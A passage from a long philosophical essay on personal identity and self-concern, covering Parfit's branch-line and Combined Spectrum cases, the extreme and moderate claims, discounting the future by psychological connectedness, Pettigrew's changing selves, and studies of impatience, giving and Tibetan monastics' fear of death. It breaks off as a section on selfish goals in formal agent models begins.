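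If Parfit's argument applies to amounts of concern, it seems to imply that a selfish agent should pay to be copied, which many people will find absurd. The weight on a lone successor is 1, and if what matters depends only on my relation to that successor, adding another shouldn't reduce it. The caring measure does reduce it, to ½, and a defender of identity who relies on Nozick's theory would reduce it to 0. Parfit claims only that nothing would be lost in division, not that it would be twice as good as survival. His comparison with a drug that doubles one's years does suggest a gain, but he calls the fact that the years run concurrently "an interesting difference" and doesn't say how much it matters. One could accept that each relation is enough to justify self-concern and still deny that two of them justify twice as much.

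Lewis's weak wish, that at least one successor live, differs from both rules. Once one successor lives, a second adds nothing. Suppose the laboratory will make two copies and painlessly destroy one of them a moment after it wakes. An agent with the weak wish loses nothing. On the caring measure, the agent still gave half its weight to the copy that lasted a moment, so an ordinary day for the other is worth only 5, instead of the 10 it would have been worth without the extra copy. It is hard to see why a selfish agent should mind so much about a brief and painless addition.

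### The original who stays behind

Parfit's best-known version of this problem is the *branch-line case*, in which the original is the successor who soon dies. A traveller who has used the teletransporter for years presses the button one day and stays conscious. An attendant explains that the new scanner records his body without destroying it, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within a few days.

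The traveller talks to his Replica by two-way television. The Replica promises to look after the traveller's wife and children and to finish his book, for which the Replica has all the drafts and intentions. This consoles the traveller only a little. He can't regard the man on the screen as himself. The Replica feels nothing if the traveller pinches himself, and will feel nothing when the traveller's heart fails. Yet Parfit maintains that the traveller's prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival".

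This is easiest to accept if the traveller considers his prospects before he presses the button. Suppose that each year of life counts equally, that the Replica will live for forty years, and that the few days on Earth add almost nothing. The old scanner would give the traveller forty years. With weights of 1 and 1, the new scanner gives him forty years and a few days. If the caring measure instead gives each successor a weight of one half, his total falls to about twenty years, although the same thing happens on Mars with either scanner. He could get nearly forty by giving nearly all the weight to the Replica, but he would need a reason to, and the obvious one, that the man on Earth will die soon, is already counted in the total.

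After the scan, the man in the cubicle and the Replica are both psychologically continuous with the man who pressed the button, but it isn't clear that they are continuous with each other. Parfit writes that continuity is transitive only if we follow it in one direction in time, and on that rule the two successors are not continuous with each other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Relation R does hold across the branches, and that this is a problem for Parfit's account of identity and survival.

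Either answer is awkward for the dying man. If the relation doesn't hold between the branches, a selfish goal that uses it gives the Replica a weight of 0 from the moment of the scan, and the man can expect only a few days of life. If the relation does hold, he has selfish reasons to care about somebody who is alive at the same time as he is, and whose toothache he will never feel. Parfit can point out that the Replica lacks only the man's experiences of the last hour or so, which seems a small loss. But under the rule that runs in one direction, the man has a selfish reason before the scan to send his money to Mars, and an hour later his selfish reason is to spend it on a cardiologist.

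## Parfit's reductionism and the case for self-interest

The advice to send the money to Mars assumes that psychological continuity can give the traveller a selfish reason to do so. Some philosophers doubt this. They argue that if only memories and intentions connect him to a later person, he has no more reason to provide for that person than for a stranger. The same would be true of anyone who saves for their own future in ordinary life, unless being the same person involves more than these links.

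### What reductionists deny

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a view of personal identity *reductionist* if, on that view, a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts, such as the survival of a brain or the memories and intentions that link one day to the next. Someone who thinks identity depends on the brain and someone who thinks it depends on psychology are both reductionists, although they disagree about whether a person survives the teletransporter.

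Reductionists can believe that people exist. Parfit borrows Hume's comparison of a person to a nation. France exists and Ruritania doesn't, but France's existence involves nothing beyond its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Reductionists don't have to be physicalists either. They can hold that a life consists of mental and physical events with the right connections between them, even if they think the mental events are not physical.

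Non-reductionists believe that identity involves a *further fact*, beyond bodily and psychological continuity. In the best-known version, each of us is a separately existing thing, such as a soul, which has a brain and experiences but is distinct from them. Others believe in the further fact without believing in souls. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that the further fact gives us our reasons for special concern about our own futures, and that the continuities have no value in themselves.

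The two sides also disagree about whether every question of identity must have an answer. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club? If the old rules didn't cover revivals, we could know everything about who met whom and still have no answer. Parfit calls such a question *empty*, because "the same club" and "a new club just like it" are two descriptions of one course of events. A reductionist has to accept that "Will the person who wakes up be me?" may also be empty.

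Most people find this hard to believe of themselves, as Williams did when he considered his own future pain. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) turns the difficulty into an argument. If it were indeterminate whether I am a certain later person, it would be indeterminate whether I will see the white room that person sees. But either I will see a white room or I won't, so it can't be indeterminate whether I am that person.

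### From Parfit to Greta Garbo

Parfit's main reply is a series of imaginary operations that he calls the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, scientists do nothing to me. In the next case, they replace a few of my cells with cells more like those of the film star Greta Garbo at 30. I wake up with slightly different eyes, a few apparent memories of her life and a new liking for acting. In each later case, they replace more cells, so the person who wakes up is physically and psychologically less like me and more like Garbo. At the far end, they destroy my brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

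There are three things one could say about the spectrum:

- I wake up in every case.
- There is a sharp borderline, on one side of which I wake up and on the other side of which I don't.
- In some of the middle cases, the question whether I wake up has no answer.

One could insist that I survive throughout a series that changes only my psychology, like Williams's, because my body survives. One could also insist that I survive throughout a series that only replaces my cells with exact duplicates, because my psychology survives. But the replica of Garbo at the far end of the Combined Spectrum has no physical or psychological connection with me, so nobody can plausibly say that I survive in every case.

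If we divide the spectrum into 1,000 steps, each replacing a thousandth of the cells, somebody who believes in a sharp borderline has to say, for example, that I live if the scientists stop after step 412 and die if they go on to step 413. The people who would wake up in these two cases are almost exactly alike. Interviewing the patients wouldn't locate the borderline. At some step they would stop claiming to be me, but a patient can be wrong about who she is.

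Someone who believes in souls can explain the borderline, since step 413 might be the one at which my soul departs. Parfit replies that the evidence could have supported this view. If a soul carried our memories and character, replacing brain cells might make no difference up to some critical percentage and then change everything at once. What we know about brains suggests that the change would be gradual, which is good evidence against such a soul. It doesn't rule out a soul that carries neither memory nor character, but nobody, including the person it belonged to, would notice if that soul came or went.

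*The Further Fact View of Personal Identity*, a 2001 dissertation, maintains that a sharp borderline is plausible after all, and that what matters in survival is continuing to be conscious or regaining consciousness. *Parfit's combined spectrum*, a Pomona College course page, notes that one can also run the argument in reverse. A reader may agree with Parfit that bodies and minds leave no room for a borderline, remain certain that their own survival can't be indeterminate, and conclude that people have indivisible souls. The page cites Swinburne as having argued this way. So the spectrum shows that we can't both deny that souls exist and hold that every question about survival has an answer. Parfit needs his evidence about brains to show which of these claims to give up.

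We could also stipulate that the patient is me as long as at least half my cells remain. Parfit has no objection to this as a convention, but an arbitrary line can't make one operation as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death. If the agent with the 100 credits gave full weight to the waker after step 500 and none to the waker after step 501, it would save everything in the first case and nothing in the second, even though the two cases differ by only a thousandth of its cells.

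### Whether reductionism leaves any reason for self-concern

Parfit distinguishes two views of what follows if reductionism is true. The *extreme claim* is that we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. The *moderate claim* is that Relation R gives us such a reason.

People on both sides of the dispute about identity are drawn to the extreme claim. Swinburne accepts it and treats it as support for the further fact. Perry, a reductionist, comes close to accepting it. In his view, I have some reason to prevent a stranger's pain, and the fact that a pain will be mine doesn't in itself add to that reason. My own pain gives me an extra reason only if it would interfere with my present projects.

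Parfit reports that he became less concerned about his own future when he became a reductionist, but remained much more concerned about it than about a stranger's. He thinks evolution explains why this concern is so hard to lose, since animals without it would be less likely to live long enough to pass on their genes. For the same reason, the fact that everybody has the concern is no evidence that we ought to have it.

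Parfit once defended the moderate claim by comparing the further fact to the sun and the continuities to the moon. The moon is faint by day but may dominate the sky after sunset, and the continuities may likewise seem more important once we stop believing in the further fact. He later concedes that Swinburne has an answer, "Night is not day." If only the further fact ever gave us reasons, removing it doesn't make anything else give us reasons.

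A case of division shows why this answer is hard to dismiss. Imagine a non-reductionist who is about to divide and who will, as a matter of further fact, be Righty. Lefty will also be psychologically continuous with him, but will claim to be the partner of the woman this man loves, so the man may reasonably hope that Lefty dies soon. He concludes that continuity alone gives him no special reason to care about anyone. If he then becomes a reductionist, he will think his relation to himself tomorrow is no better than the relation he thought he had to Lefty. He can accept Parfit's claim that Relation R is as good as ordinary survival, and infer that ordinary survival gives him no special reason to care about his future either.

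Defenders of the moderate claim can point out that parents have reasons for special concern about their children without being identical to them. If that relation can justify special concern, perhaps Relation R can too. An extremist will ask why a parent should care now about what happens to the child in ten years if the child has no special reason to care about it. Concern for a child also differs from self-concern in that a parent doesn't anticipate feeling the child's pain, and perhaps only a further fact would make such anticipation appropriate. Parfit concludes that the moderate and extreme claims are both defensible and that he has no argument to refute either.

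*Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* also starts from cases in which identity seems to break down, but it argues for the stronger conclusion that nobody can rationally give special weight to their own interests. It also argues that this conclusion holds on a wider range of theories of identity than Parfit's argument allows.

Mark Johnston rejects the assumption, shared by Swinburne and the extremists, that ordinary self-concern needs a further fact to support it. He thinks it never depended on one. People look after their own futures long before they have any theory of what a person is, and those who stop believing in souls still have the same reason to go to the dentist. If identity turns out to consist in bodily and psychological facts, they have learned more about what they cared about, but they haven't learned that they were wrong to care about it.

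Parfit could reply that most of us are strongly inclined to think there must always be a yes-or-no answer to whether we survive, which only a further fact could guarantee, and that his own concern weakened when he gave up this belief. But a person's reasons don't have to depend on every false belief they hold about what they care about. People who thought that a vital force kept them alive still had good reason to avoid poison. Johnston's reply therefore seems to me to remove much of the reason to accept the extreme claim. It doesn't answer the argument from fission, which doesn't assume that anyone relied on a further fact.

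### Caring less about a more distant self

Even if the moderate claim is true, an agent may not have equal reason to care about every part of its future. According to what Parfit calls the *self-interest theory*, the supremely rational aim for each person is that their own life go as well as possible, which requires equal concern for every part of that life. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that my feelings a year from now should matter to me as much as my feelings in the next minute, if I could predict them equally well.

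Parfit uses his account of what matters to argue against the requirement that I care equally about all parts of my future. My concern about my future rests on two relations, continuity and connectedness, and connectedness weakens as memories fade and aims change. If one of my reasons for caring will hold to a lesser degree, it can't be irrational for me to care less. He asks us to compare a day of pain tomorrow with a day of pain in forty years, when I will have far fewer direct links to the person I am now.

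Suppose an agent's connectedness to a later self falls by 10% with each year that separates them. If the agent's concern is proportional to connectedness, the weight on a stage *n* years away is 0.9ⁿ. But Parfit also counts continuity as a reason for concern, and continuity doesn't fade over an ordinary life. If half the agent's concern follows continuity and half follows connectedness, the weight is ½ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ, as shown in the right-hand column below.

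| Years from now | Weight if only connectedness counts | Weight if continuity counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

An agent can choose between a dinner worth 4 tonight and a concert worth 6 later. It should wait up to three years for the concert if only connectedness counts, and up to ten if continuity counts for half.

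Parfit's discount depends on how much a person changes, unlike the usual kind, in which people care less about an event merely because it is further off. He is willing to assume that the usual kind is irrational. His discount should be close to zero over the next month for most people, but it could be steep over a single night for an agent that the laboratory alters. A constant rate of 10 per cent a year is only an illustration.

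Critics object that such a discount permits gross imprudence. In Parfit's example, a boy starts smoking although he knows that it may make him suffer terribly in fifty years. Suppose the pleasure is worth 1 unit now and the suffering amounts to 100. In the middle column, the suffering counts for about half a unit, so smoking is the sensible choice. Dufner (2011), in *Subjective Prudential Value*, answers the objection with a similar case, in which Jones can have 1 unit of happiness now in exchange for 100 units of grief in the distant future. Even with a discount of 20 per cent, the grief still counts for 80. That holds only if the discount is applied once rather than compounded every year. In the right-hand column, the smoker's suffering counts for about 50. Whether the discount justifies his smoking therefore depends largely on how much of his concern varies with continuity, and Parfit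 gives no figure for that.

A defender of equal concern can reply that all the parts of my future are equally mine. Parfit compares this with the claim that all my relatives are equally my relatives. In one sense that is true, and since Darwin we have known that even birds are my relatives. But if I leave most of my money to my children, my cousins can't demand equal shares on this ground. In 1973 Parfit said that kinship has no degrees in its logic but does have degrees in its nature, and he thinks the same is true of being me.

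The comparison shows that a person need not care equally about all parts of their future just because all of them are equally theirs. It doesn't show that weaker connectedness justifies less concern. Parfit once tried to derive that further claim from the principle that it is never irrational to think a relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree. He came to agree with the philosopher Shelly Kagan that this begs the question, because anyone who thinks connectedness is an exception will reject the principle. His later argument relies on the principle being hard to deny for connectedness, as it is for friendship or indebtedness.

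*Persons in Prospect* suggests one way of denying it. The essay argues that Parfit runs several questions together when he asks what matters in survival. One is why I should have first-personal concern for whoever survives. Another is which aspects of my present self I would like to see survive. I may want my sense of humour and my friendships to last, and therefore hope for a closely connected future. It doesn't follow that toothache at eighty is any less my problem if they don't last.

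Parfit agrees that something is badly wrong with the boy who smokes, but he no longer thinks the boy must be irrational. He proposes to call great imprudence immoral instead. The boy feels about his future self much as people feel about strangers, and it is wrong to impose a painful early death on a stranger. Like future generations, future selves have no vote and can't defend themselves.

This gives the boy a reason to stop, though not a selfish one. Parfit accepts the drawback that it also strengthens the case for forcing people to be prudent. People can usually tell others to mind their own business when they harm only themselves, but we think we may often prevent serious wrongdoing, and on this view great imprudence is seriously wrong.

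### "I" and "now"

Parfit has another argument against the self-interest theory, which does not depend on any view about personal identity. It develops a question that Sidgwick raised. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else. Sidgwick saw that one could just as well ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a larger one later.

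He linked this question to Hume's view of the self. If the self is only a series of feelings, it is hard to see why one part of the series should care more about another part of it than about some other series. That thought leads to the extreme claim. Parfit finds a simpler argument in the same passage, which depends on comparing how three theories treat the agent and the present:

| Theory | May I give special weight to myself? | May I give special weight to my aims now? |
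|---|---|---|
| Rational benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

According to rational benevolence, which Sidgwick accepted, everyone should promote the greatest total happiness. According to the present-aim theory, I should do what best fulfils my present aims, whatever they are. The self-interest theory is a hybrid in which a reason can be a reason for me without being one for you, but can't be a reason for me now without also being one for me at other times.

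Parfit calls his objection to the self-interest theory the *appeal to full relativity*. The word "I" refers to a particular person in the same way that "now" refers to a particular time, and whenever I deliberate, I am asking what I should do now. If the theory lets me favour a person because he is me, its defenders must explain why I may not favour an aim because I have it now. The weights *c(s)* in the formula for a selfish goal likewise depend on both an agent *i* and a time *t*, but a self-interest theorist gives all my future stages the same weight at whatever time I consider them.

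The appeal doesn't imply that people should live for the moment, because the present-aim theory concerns what a person now wants, and a person may now want very much to avoid future pain. Parfit describes a person in pain who can end it at once by pressing a button, but knows that it will then return within minutes and last for fifty years. If he does nothing, the pain will stop for good after another minute. If he should always improve his present state of mind, whatever happens later, he should press the button. Parfit suspects that the absurdity of this conclusion put Sidgwick off the whole comparison between "I" and "now".

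The self-interest theorist may not need a special reason for treating persons and times differently. Adams, who doesn't find the theory plausible, points out that everyone considers some things important and others not. Parfit thinks we have reason to avoid pain but perhaps not the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for the difference because it strikes him as evident. Those who find it equally evident that a person's whole life matters to them in a way that other lives don't can answer the same way. As Parfit says, the similarity between "I" and "now" is only formal. I think this similarity shows that the self-interest theory, like its rivals, is a view about what matters that needs defending, but it doesn't show that the theory is inconsistent.

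### Whether "it is me" is a reason

The self-interest theory also assumes that "it is me" is a reason for extra concern, which Setiya denies. As Guillot and O'Brien reconstruct his argument, it starts from the principle that whatever relation lets me think of a thing in a certain way should also explain what it is rational for me to do about it. I can think "My glass is here" because the glass is close to me, and this also explains why it makes sense to reach for it. I can think of myself as "I" because I know my own beliefs, posture and actions directly, without inference or testimony, but knowing about someone directly is no reason to care more about what happens to her.

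Setiya considers adding that I am also the one who carries out my intentions. But he objects that this makes me valuable to myself only as a means of getting things done, which is how the cataloguer valued itself.

Guillot and O'Brien answer that people don't ordinarily use themselves as tools. Somebody with one paralysed hand might lift it with the other and type with it, but that is using the hand as an instrument, which is quite unlike ordinary typing. When I decide whether to type, I set the goal and judge what would serve it. I don't consider whether I or somebody else would be the best tool for it. They argue that I can't value anything without giving the valuer some standing, just as it would be absurd for an Olympic champion to treasure a medal while having no faith in the judges.

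One could object that other people set goals too, so this is a reason to respect anyone who does. Guillot and O'Brien accept this reason, but they think each agent also has a reason in her own case, because she can question other people's decisions from outside, whereas she presupposes her own standing in every question she asks.

Even if they are right, this is much less than the self-interest theory needs. They say that self-concern in their sense doesn't mean ranking oneself above others, and they borrow a comparison from the philosopher Richard Wollheim. I insure my house and not yours, but this doesn't show that I would rather a fire burned your house than mine. Their kind of self-concern also doesn't have to aim at well-being. A resistance fighter may be concerned about her future as her own and therefore choose to risk her life for what she believes in.

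The account also has trouble explaining my concern for my future self. The person I can move just by acting is the one who exists now, and Guillot and O'Brien think the present matters specially for the same reason: it is the only time at which anyone can act. They suggest we care about the future because we can foresee that later events will be present. But I can foresee this about a stranger's future toothache too. The explanation works only for events that will be present to *me*, so it needs an answer to the question of persistence.

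### When caring helps to make the future one's own

*Care for one's own future experiences* (2004) makes the more radical proposal that the special care I feel for some future experiences is part of what makes them mine. It argues that philosophers have run into insuperable problems by first asking what makes a future experience mine and then why that should make me care. It credits its proposal, on one interpretation, to the philosopher Marya Schechtman. Register's account of persons, on which self-concern marks out the being that matters, is a similar view.

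The obvious objection is that the proposal is circular. If I care about tomorrow's headache in this special way because it will be mine, and it will be mine because I care about it in this way, neither fact explains the other. Butler raised the same objection to memory theories of identity. A defender of the new proposal has to describe the special care without saying whose future it concerns, just as quasi-memory leaves open whose experience it was, and has to explain that care by something other than identity. *Care for one's own future experiences* attempts this with what it calls diachronic mental holism, roughly the idea that mental states at different times are parts of one whole.

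If that explanation succeeds, it removes the circle, but it still has to pick out the right experiences. The brainwashed man who winced at Joe Biden's injection cared about it in just the way people care about their own pain, but that didn't make the injection his, so care can't be enough. Under the proposal, care is only *part* of what makes an experience mine, and the rest may have to come from the bodily or psychological facts that reductionists started with.

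If my caring helps to make tomorrow's pain mine, then the fact that it will be mine isn't a wholly independent reason for me to start caring. If someone who feels nothing for his old age asks why he should, the answer would be that his indifference makes the old man less fully him.

### Selves that want different things

All these views leave a practical difficulty for an agent whose values will change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew summarises a book he wrote after wondering for a long time whether to adopt a child. He knew that many people who are indifferent to having children become devoted parents. His present values favoured one choice, but the values he would have as a parent might favour the other, and the usual advice to choose according to one's values doesn't settle which values to use.

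Pettigrew suggests that a person should think of himself as a collective of selves with different values. The current self decides for the collective, a power he received from earlier selves and will pass on to later ones. His decisions affect later selves, so he has to give their values some weight, though perhaps less than his own. He may also owe something to past selves if they made sacrifices that put him where he is.

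An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can change the decision. Suppose all the selves can score a life on one scale. The current self gives 7 to a life without children and 5 to life as a parent. If he adopts, his later self will give life as a parent 10, and if he doesn't, his values will stay as they are. With equal weights for the current and later selves, adopting scores 7.5 and not adopting scores 7, so he should adopt even though he doesn't want to. If he gives the later self a weight of 0.3 and the current self 0.7, adopting scores 6.5 and he should not adopt.

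The decision reverses if the agent also owes a debt of gratitude to a past self who gave up a great deal for a life of travel, and who gives 9 to a life without children and 2 to life as a parent. With weights of 0.4 for the current self, 0.4 for the later self and 0.2 for the past self, adopting scores 6.4 and remaining childless scores 7.4. Pettigrew's principles require some weight for later selves, and for past selves to whom one owes a debt, but he acknowledges that they don't determine how much.

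He compares these duties to the moral duties we have to other people, and one could accept them without settling whether the later parent is numerically the same person. Like Parfit's treatment of the boy who smokes, this comparison makes looking after one's future a matter of fairness rather than self-interest. It also raises a problem that seldom arises with fairness to other people, because the current self can decide which later self will exist. Suppose the laboratory offers to replace the agent's love of music with a passion for staring at wallpaper. The new self would give a life spent that way the highest possible rating, so a simple weighted average of the two selves' ratings might require the music lover to accept the offer.

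## Surveys and experiments on how people treat their future selves

Parfit reported that he became less concerned about his own future when he became a reductionist, but this is only one person's account of himself. Psychologists have since tested whether other people also care less about a later self they expect to be different, and whether this leaves them with more concern for everyone else. Most of the evidence about money fits that idea, but the evidence about death contradicts it.

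### Which changes philosophers think they would survive

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, ran a survey in 2020 that 1,785 philosophers completed. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 44 per cent of those who answered the question about personal identity accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view. Respondents could endorse more than one view, and many gave some other answer.

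They were more divided about the teletransporter. Of the 1,575 who answered, 40 per cent thought the traveller would die and 35 per cent thought the traveller would survive. Of the 1,016 who answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 54 per cent counted it as death and 27 per cent as survival. A philosopher can consistently hold a psychological view and expect to die in both cases, since Parfit's Narrow version of that view implies this.

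A survey of opinion can't show which answer is right. Professional philosophers are so evenly split on the teletransporter that many of them must be wrong. The survey also records only what they say about an imaginary machine, and people's choices about their own money might depend on a different relation to their future selves.

### Money now or money for a later self

Researchers measure impatience by asking people to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. A person's *discount factor* for a year is the fraction of a payment's value that remains, for that person, when the payment is delayed by a year. Someone who is indifferent between $60 today and $100 in a year has a discount factor of 0.6. If people's concern for their future selves depends on psychological connectedness, they should discount more steeply over periods in which they expect to change more.

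In an early test, Shane Frederick (2003) found that people who expected to be much the same in twenty years were hardly more patient over those years than people who expected to be very different. Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, tested instead whether each person's patience varied with their connectedness to their future self. They asked 39 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how connected they were to themselves at six dates up to forty years away, and to say which later sums would be worth as much to them as earlier ones. The students tended to be most impatient over the intervals in which their connectedness fell furthest, with a median correlation of −0.65 between the fall and the discount factor.

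This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Bartels and Rips acknowledge. The students expected to change fastest in the next few years and were also most impatient about those years, so anything else that changes quickly at first and slowly later would correlate with their impatience in a similar way. When Bartels and Rips compared students with one another, as Frederick had, they too found mostly negligible correlations.

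They then had students make choices on behalf of fictional characters. Each character would go through one upheaval, such as a religious conversion or a return home after a kidnapping, in ten, twenty or thirty years. A student might choose between $1,650 for the character in five years and $4,740 in fifteen. On a scale of patience from 1 to 4, the 36 students averaged 2.86 for intervals that contained an upheaval and 3.18 for the others. Another experiment, with 52 students, used events that seemed unlikely to affect a character's desire for money or chance of receiving it, such as learning that one was adopted. The gap narrowed to 2.96 against 3.11 but remained statistically significant.

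Because the upheavals came equally often at each date, the passage of time alone can't explain these results. But the students were making decisions about fictional characters' money, and they knew about the characters' conversions and kidnappings decades in advance. The results for burdens were also less clear. Someone who cares less about a later self should be more willing to leave chores to that self. Students showed this tendency when they scheduled extra workdays for the characters, but it was not statistically significant.

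Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, instead changed what people believed about their own futures. A week or two before graduation, 141 students read a short passage saying either that graduation radically changes a person's core identity or that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. They then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, knowing that a lottery winner would receive one of their own choices. Students who had read about change wanted an extra $67 on average to wait the year, compared with $51 for those who had read about stability.

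Students who expect to change might be less patient because they don't know what they will want to buy. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky let half of 118 other young adults put off choosing a shop until the certificate arrived. Having that option made people more willing to wait, but reading about change reduced patience about as much with the option as without it.

In a third experiment, 97 students all received the same information and considered how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the coming year. One group had to consider finding two reasons, which sounds easy, and the other ten, which sounds hard enough to raise doubts. Payments a year away kept 65 per cent of their value for the first group and 48 per cent for the second. In a repetition with 71 adults online, the figures were 66 and 54 per cent. These differences are large given that the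 students' average ratings of connectedness were so close (4.7 and 4.3), so the task may also have affected their patience in some other way.

Bartels and Urminsky also found a modest correlation across individuals, of the kind Frederick had looked for but not found. Students who rated themselves as more connected to their future selves made more patient choices three weeks later. The correlation was 0.29 among the 57 students who returned for the second part.

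Bartels and Urminsky summarise related findings that the psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues reported in 2009. Hershfield's team recorded people's brain activity while they made judgements about their present self, their future self and others. People whose activity was most similar for their present and future selves tended to discount future money least. People with more savings and property also rated themselves as more similar to the person they would be in ten years. Feeling close to a future self may lead people to save, but having savings may also make the future look more settled, and a correlation can't distinguish these explanations.

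The cause is clearer in the graduation experiment, because students were randomly assigned the passages they read. The experiment shows that people give a later self less weight when they expect it to be different. Because of the random assignment, however, the experiment can't show how patient the students should have been. Bartels and Urminsky suggest that impatience might be justified for people who are right about how much they will change, but the passages led the two groups to opposite beliefs about the same event, so at least one group was wrong.

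We also can't tell from these choices whether the impatient students thought of the graduates they would be next year as less fully themselves or simply cared less about them, because either would lower the weight *c(s)* in the formula for a selfish goal.

### Giving next year's money away

Parfit also wrote that other people seemed closer to him once he had changed his view of himself. *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) tested whether weaker ties to a later self make people more generous. Participants had a chance of winning $6 and decided in advance how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Some would get the money in a week and others in a year.

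In the first study, of 125 adults, people who felt less connected to their later selves gave away more of the money due to them in a year (the correlation between connectedness and giving was −0.26). Connectedness made no difference to what they gave from money due in a week, when few would expect to have changed much. The second and third studies, of 155 adults and 140 students, changed people's beliefs about how stable they were. Those who came to expect more change gave away more of the money due in a year, but not of the money due in a week.

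The students in the third study also chose between earlier and later payments. Those who had read about change chose the later payment 18 times on average, compared with nearly 22 times for the others. This reproduces the earlier result about patience, though not independently, since Bartels was an author of both papers.

People can give more to children in need without caring more about them, if they care less about their own future selves. Suppose a donor puts a weight of 1 on next year's self and 0.6 on a child, and a dollar would do each of them equal good. The donor keeps the dollar. If the weight on next year's self falls to 0.5 and the weight on the child stays at 0.6, the donor gives the dollar to the child.

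A fourth study compared later selves with friends. Participants listed the ten people closest to them, excluding partners and children, and divided an imaginary $155 between one of these people now and themselves at a later date. The 68 participants included in the analysis tended to give the other person more when they felt more connected to that person than to their own later self. In a pilot study, people rated their connection to the closest person on their list about 20 points higher than their connection to themselves in thirty years.

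### The monastics who feared for themselves

The students had at most a few minutes to absorb a new belief about themselves, whereas Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns study the doctrine that there is no lasting self as a central part of their religion. Buddhist philosophers teach that accepting this doctrine removes the fear of death and makes people less self-centred. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected to confirm this in *Death and the Self*, which compared monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and mostly Christian or nonreligious Americans.

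The researchers asked 520 people how connected they were to themselves in a week, a year and five years, and whether they had a core self that would never change. In a larger sample of 1,585, they measured the fear of dying within a year, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". The table gives the average ratings and, in the last column, the result of a choice about medicine.

| Group | Connectedness to later selves (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
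|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| Americans | 79 | 5.5 | 3.1 (Christian), 3.3 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |

The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group. All of them rated their connectedness to themselves in five years at zero. From a list of reasons not to fear death, 95 per cent chose the one that no self stays the same over time. Yet they feared losing the self far more than any other group did. Thirty senior Buddhist scholars, answering as a good Buddhist ideally would, rated this fear at only 2.2.

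In the question about medicine, 1,181 monastics, Hindus and Americans imagined having six months to live. They could take a single dose that would give them six more months, or give it to a stranger with the same illness, whose life it might extend by anything from a month to more than five years. Almost three quarters of the monastics would have kept the dose even when it would give the stranger more than five years, roughly twice the proportion of any other group.

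On a simple reading of Parfit, people who stop believing in a lasting self should become less attached to their own future and relatively more concerned about others. Suppose people weight their own extra months by the connectedness they report, and weight each of a stranger's months at 0.01. With a weight of 0.06, a monastic's six months count for 0.36, so the monastic should give up the medicine if the stranger would gain more than three years. With a weight of 0.79, an American should keep it unless the stranger would gain almost forty years. In their actual answers, the monastics required a larger gain for the stranger than the Americans did.

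The monastics also showed unusual concern for their own survival in the choice about medicine, which didn't use the fear questionnaire's scale. This is evidence against their having misread that scale, on which 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect" until the researchers reversed the scores. Reversing the monastics' average again, to correct for such a misreading, gives about 2.3, almost exactly what the scholars recommended. Nichols and colleagues doubt that the result is a fluke because the two measures agree and because they sampled two distant monasteries.

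They also consider whether the monastics were just more honest than the others, or thought their own lives would do more good than a stranger's. The study can't rule out either explanation of the choice about medicine. It also can't show that the doctrine itself makes people fearful, because monastics weren't randomly assigned to monasteries and differ from the other groups in many ways besides their beliefs about the self.

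Nichols and colleagues suspect that the doctrine changes what the monastics say about themselves more than how they remember and anticipate their lives. When I recall my first kiss, it seems to have happened to me, however much I have changed since. The Tibetan saint Milarepa, in an account of his life, likewise describes his overwhelming grief at finding his mother's bones as his own experience. The monastics may keep this sense of being one person throughout a single life but lose the conviction that they will continue into the next. Death would then threaten the only self they still believe in, whereas Hindus and Christians can expect an immortal soul to survive it. But the monastics reported as much belief in life after death as the other religious groups, so on this explanation they must expect an afterlife without feeling that it will be theirs.

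If this is right, the monastics use one tracing relation to answer questions about connectedness and another when they think about dying. The question about connectedness covered personality, likes, beliefs, values and goals, but not memories. People can expect all their traits to change and still anticipate tomorrow's pain as their own. The Hindus' answers show a similar separation. They expected their traits to change about as much as the lay Buddhists did, but believed in an unchanging core almost as strongly as the Americans did.

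Parfit's claims about what people have reason to care about are compatible with this result, since he never took the persistence of self-concern as evidence that it was justified. The monastics' fear might be irrational, as their tradition teaches. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that people acquire from doctrine, which argument can remove, and an innate grasping at the self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show whether people who had also lost the innate grasping would be less afraid of death or more willing to give the medicine away.

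## Selfish goals in formal models of agents

The monastics learned through study that there is no lasting self, but nobody had to teach them to fear their own deaths. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asks about the origin of such concern for oneself. People seem to care more about themselves than about others, yet a newborn's brain can't contain a description of the particular person it belongs to. Dai assumes that if people are selfish, evolution made them so. To find out what kind of decision procedure would make an agent selfish, he asks how a programmer could build such an agent.

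### Three designs

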